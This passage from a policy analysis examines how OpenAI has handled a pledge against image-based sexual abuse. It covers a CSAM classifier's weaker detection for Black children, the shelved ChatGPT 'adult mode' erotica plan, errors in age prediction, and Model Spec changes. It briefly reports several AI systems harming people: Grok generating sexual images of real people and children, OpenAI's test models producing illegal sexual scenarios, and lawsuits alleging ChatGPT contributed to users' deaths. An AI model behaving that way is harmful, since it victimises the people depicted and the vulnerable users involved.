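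OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, with sections on its known limitations and its performance across demographic groups. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups OpenAI reported. If the test images are representative, Black children are much less likely to benefit from the tool.

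Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers do not release model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are better or worse. The gap may come partly from the data, which OpenAI obtains from third parties, and the racial categories do not reliably indicate how people look. But OpenAI now knows about the weakness, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it should investigate the causes and show that the classifier has improved.

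OpenAI also uses its monitoring to intervene earlier. When someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, a new warning explains the consequences and tells them where to get help. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

The classifier and the warnings address only the part of the pledge that concerns children. For adult NCII, OpenAI can test whether its models will sexualise photographs of real people who have volunteered for the test. This would avoid the legal obstacle that limits work on CSAM, and OpenAI could publish the result as a separate row in its next system card.

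## The plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT

Adult mode, OpenAI's shelved plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, would probably not have broken the pledge, because it would have produced only text and the pledge is about images. But it would have removed a safeguard that OpenAI described to senators three months after signing. When OpenAI halted the plan in March 2026, press accounts gave several reasons, but the pledge was not among them.

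### OpenAI's rules on sexual content before the promise

OpenAI was openly considering whether to allow sexual content before it signed the pledge. On 8 May 2024 it published a first draft of its Model Spec, a document specifying how it wants its models to behave (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). Under the draft, models were not to serve content unfit for a professional setting, such as erotica. However, OpenAI added in commentary that it was exploring "whether we can responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content" (not safe for work) in age-appropriate contexts (quoted in Windows Central, *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*).

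Some commentators concluded that OpenAI was planning pornography. But a spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography" and that deepfakes were unacceptable. OpenAI's usage rules at the time required outside developers to keep "sexually explicit or suggestive content" out of their apps, except for science and education, according to GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI*.

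On 12 February 2025, less than eight weeks after Park's letter to the senators, OpenAI revised the Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company presented the revision as a defence of intellectual freedom. The only sexual content that OpenAI (2025) ruled out in every circumstance was content involving minors. Models were still not to generate erotica by default, but could in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. OpenAI said many people had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring one while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

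Fortune (2025) reported that the revision permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, but OpenAI's own example was stricter. If a user asked for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model could refuse or write a non-explicit version, but an explicit story would break the rule.

### From Altman's promise to the halt

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in mid-October 2025, promising in a post on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December (heise online, *Adult Mode*). He did not explain how explicit the erotica would be or how people would prove their age. Two months earlier, he had told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had resisted temptations such as adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

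After the promise, the Model Spec of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025) still barred erotica by default in text, audio and pictures. It replaced the exception for "creative" contexts with one for "artistic" contexts and left the line on deepfakes unchanged. It also classed the ban on erotica as a "system" rule, which OpenAI can override for particular products or groups of users, for example because of their age. OpenAI could therefore have allowed erotica for adults without rewriting the rule for everyone else.

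December passed without a launch. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave a new date of early 2026, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. In December, OpenAI did add a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

In January 2026 all eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI warned against the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI continued anyway, though in early March it postponed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users. Altman had left open which kinds of explicit content adult mode would produce, but the Journal reported that it would produce text and not images, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson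 described the result as smut rather than pornography.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 March that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, as AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported. The company had told the Financial Times, which broke the story, that it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced it was closing Sora, its video generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes both decisions partly to a retreat from consumer experiments, and notes that Sora used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. Closing Sora probably did more to limit image-based sexual abuse than halting adult mode, because Sora could make videos of people, while adult mode would not have generated images. But since the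 reported reasons were commercial, the closure is not evidence that OpenAI was acting on the pledge.

### Arguments for and against adult mode

Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". He compared erotica in ChatGPT to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not, and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The argument is strong as far as the content goes, because written erotica about fictional adults is widely available in bookshops and harms no identifiable person. A company that refuses to write it ought to have a reason.

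There is also plenty of demand. About one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to research by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that if big companies retreated, the market would open to "less corporatized" ones. If those companies have weaker safeguards against deepfakes, a refusal by OpenAI could leave victims no better off.

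Critics mostly worried about the product rather than the erotica itself. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography, was among them. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and said no one yet knew how addictive language models could be. OpenAI's advisers expected minors to find a way in and feared that adults would become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One adviser mentioned people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". When OpenAI halted the plan, it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, according to The Next Web.

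The comparison with films is weakest on dependence, because a film doesn't answer viewers, remember what they like or offer to continue tomorrow. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* reported Altman's statement that new tools made it safe to relax the rules "in most cases", but by March the company was saying that the effects needed long-term research. Its advisers had argued something similar, though this doesn't prove them right about the harm, since nobody had good evidence on how erotic chats affect people over years. Critics did have a figure to support their concerns about access by minors.

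### What the 12% error rate measures

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is over or under 18 from the way they use it. According to Engadget's summary of the Journal's report, this system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. That figure excludes adults mistaken for minors, so it isn't the system's overall error rate. The share of adult-mode users who would have been minors also depends on how many adults used the feature.

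Reports based on the Financial Times are less precise. Axios and heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* both put the error rate above 10% but don't specify whose ages the system got wrong. The Next Web puts it at about 10% and interprets that as one in ten of all users. These figures may be imprecise versions of the same measurement or results from a different test.

Engadget put ChatGPT's weekly teenage users at around 100 million and concluded that millions of minors would have had access to erotic chats. With a 12% error rate, the system would have classed 12 million of them as adults. Fewer would have used adult mode, because not all of them would have looked for it. OpenAI had also planned to apply its teenage settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age. It could have reduced the error further by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but more adults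 would then have been asked to prove their age.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both may be true, and the reported error rate applied only "at one point", so the system may have improved since. But even at a tenth of that rate, it would have misclassified 1.2 million teenagers. Checking the identity of everyone who wanted erotica would have answered the critics better, though it would have required people to link their identity to very private conversations.

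### The reported trouble with training on sexual content

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and that its engineers found it harder than they expected to make the models produce it reliably. In 2022 OpenAI had reasoned that it could always teach a model something new later, but the experience with adult mode suggests this can be difficult, at least when the developer wants only some kinds of sexual content.

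Accounts of the second problem differ. According to The Next Web, models trained on datasets with sexual content also generated illegal scenarios, including bestiality and incest, which OpenAI had trouble filtering out. heise online says OpenAI had difficulty reliably removing illegal content from the training material, which could have caused the illegal output.

Neither outlet specifies whether the material was text or images. Text seems more likely, because OpenAI was building a text feature and "scenarios" is a natural word for stories, but a model that writes text can also learn from pictures. The reports also don't mention CSAM or intimate images of real people, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI had found abuse images in its training data.

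### Grok and OpenAI's investors

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people, including children. Axios reports that Grok produced illegal child sexual abuse material when prompted, and that users could still make sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI issued a safety fix.

The Grok scandal "spooked" OpenAI's investors, according to Axios. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", as The Next Web recounts. Investors had just seen how much condemnation a chatbot company could attract over sexual content, and how a fix could fail. The cases differed, though, because Grok's failure involved pictures of real people, which adult mode would not have made.

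Some employees objected too, asking how erotica served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. According to heise online, someone who had reportedly left over the plan told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Outsiders can't easily tell which objection was decisive, but a scandal at xAI, which had not signed the pledge, seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision more than its own promise did.

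### The position in December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have revived adult mode. In early September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

OpenAI has kept working on age controls, which any adult mode would need. In August it began introducing a stricter teen mode and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media had found that the promised safeguards were not working as OpenAI had described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*), which would limit the value of identifying teenagers.

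OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI left its "red-line principles" unchanged, which in the October 2025 version included never letting its models help create CSAM. The comparison makes a new general permission for erotica unlikely, but it is too broad to establish the exact rule on sexual content.

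The rules for users have changed more clearly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", CSAM, and exposing minors to sexual content. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could mislead people about what is authentic. They contain no general ban on erotica for adults. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list the removal of such a ban among the latest changes, so the company probably dropped it earlier.

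### Adult mode and the three commitments

Written erotica about consenting fictional adults is not image-based sexual abuse, so OpenAI could have trained on it without breaking the commitment to source data responsibly. If the trouble the Financial Times reported involved images, the commitment would apply, and OpenAI would need to explain where the images came from and how it screened them.

The episode reflects mildly well on OpenAI's stress-testing. Its engineers found that the models produced illegal scenarios, and the company did not release the models. The pledge asks for this kind of process, though only for images. OpenAI also had several other reasons to stop.

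The decision to offer only text mattered most for the promise to remove nude images. A text feature gives a developer little reason to keep nudity in its image generator's training data. If OpenAI had planned to offer erotic pictures, it could have argued that nude images were appropriate for "the purpose of the model".

Park had cited the ban on erotic content to the senators as a safeguard. Such a ban is simple because a system that refuses everything sexual doesn't have to work out who is in the picture or whether they agreed. Once OpenAI allows some sexual content, its safeguards have to tell a fictional character from a user's former partner. OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty in the October 2025 Spec, which told models to assume that users have the right to share the material they supply, because a model often lacks the context to judge.

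Keeping pictures out of adult mode would have avoided most of this problem, as long as the image checks stayed as strict as before. It would not have helped someone whose former partner asked ChatGPT for an explicit story that named them. OpenAI's ban on "non-consensual intimate content" seems broad enough to cover such a story, but the White House wrote the pledge for images, so it does not cover text.
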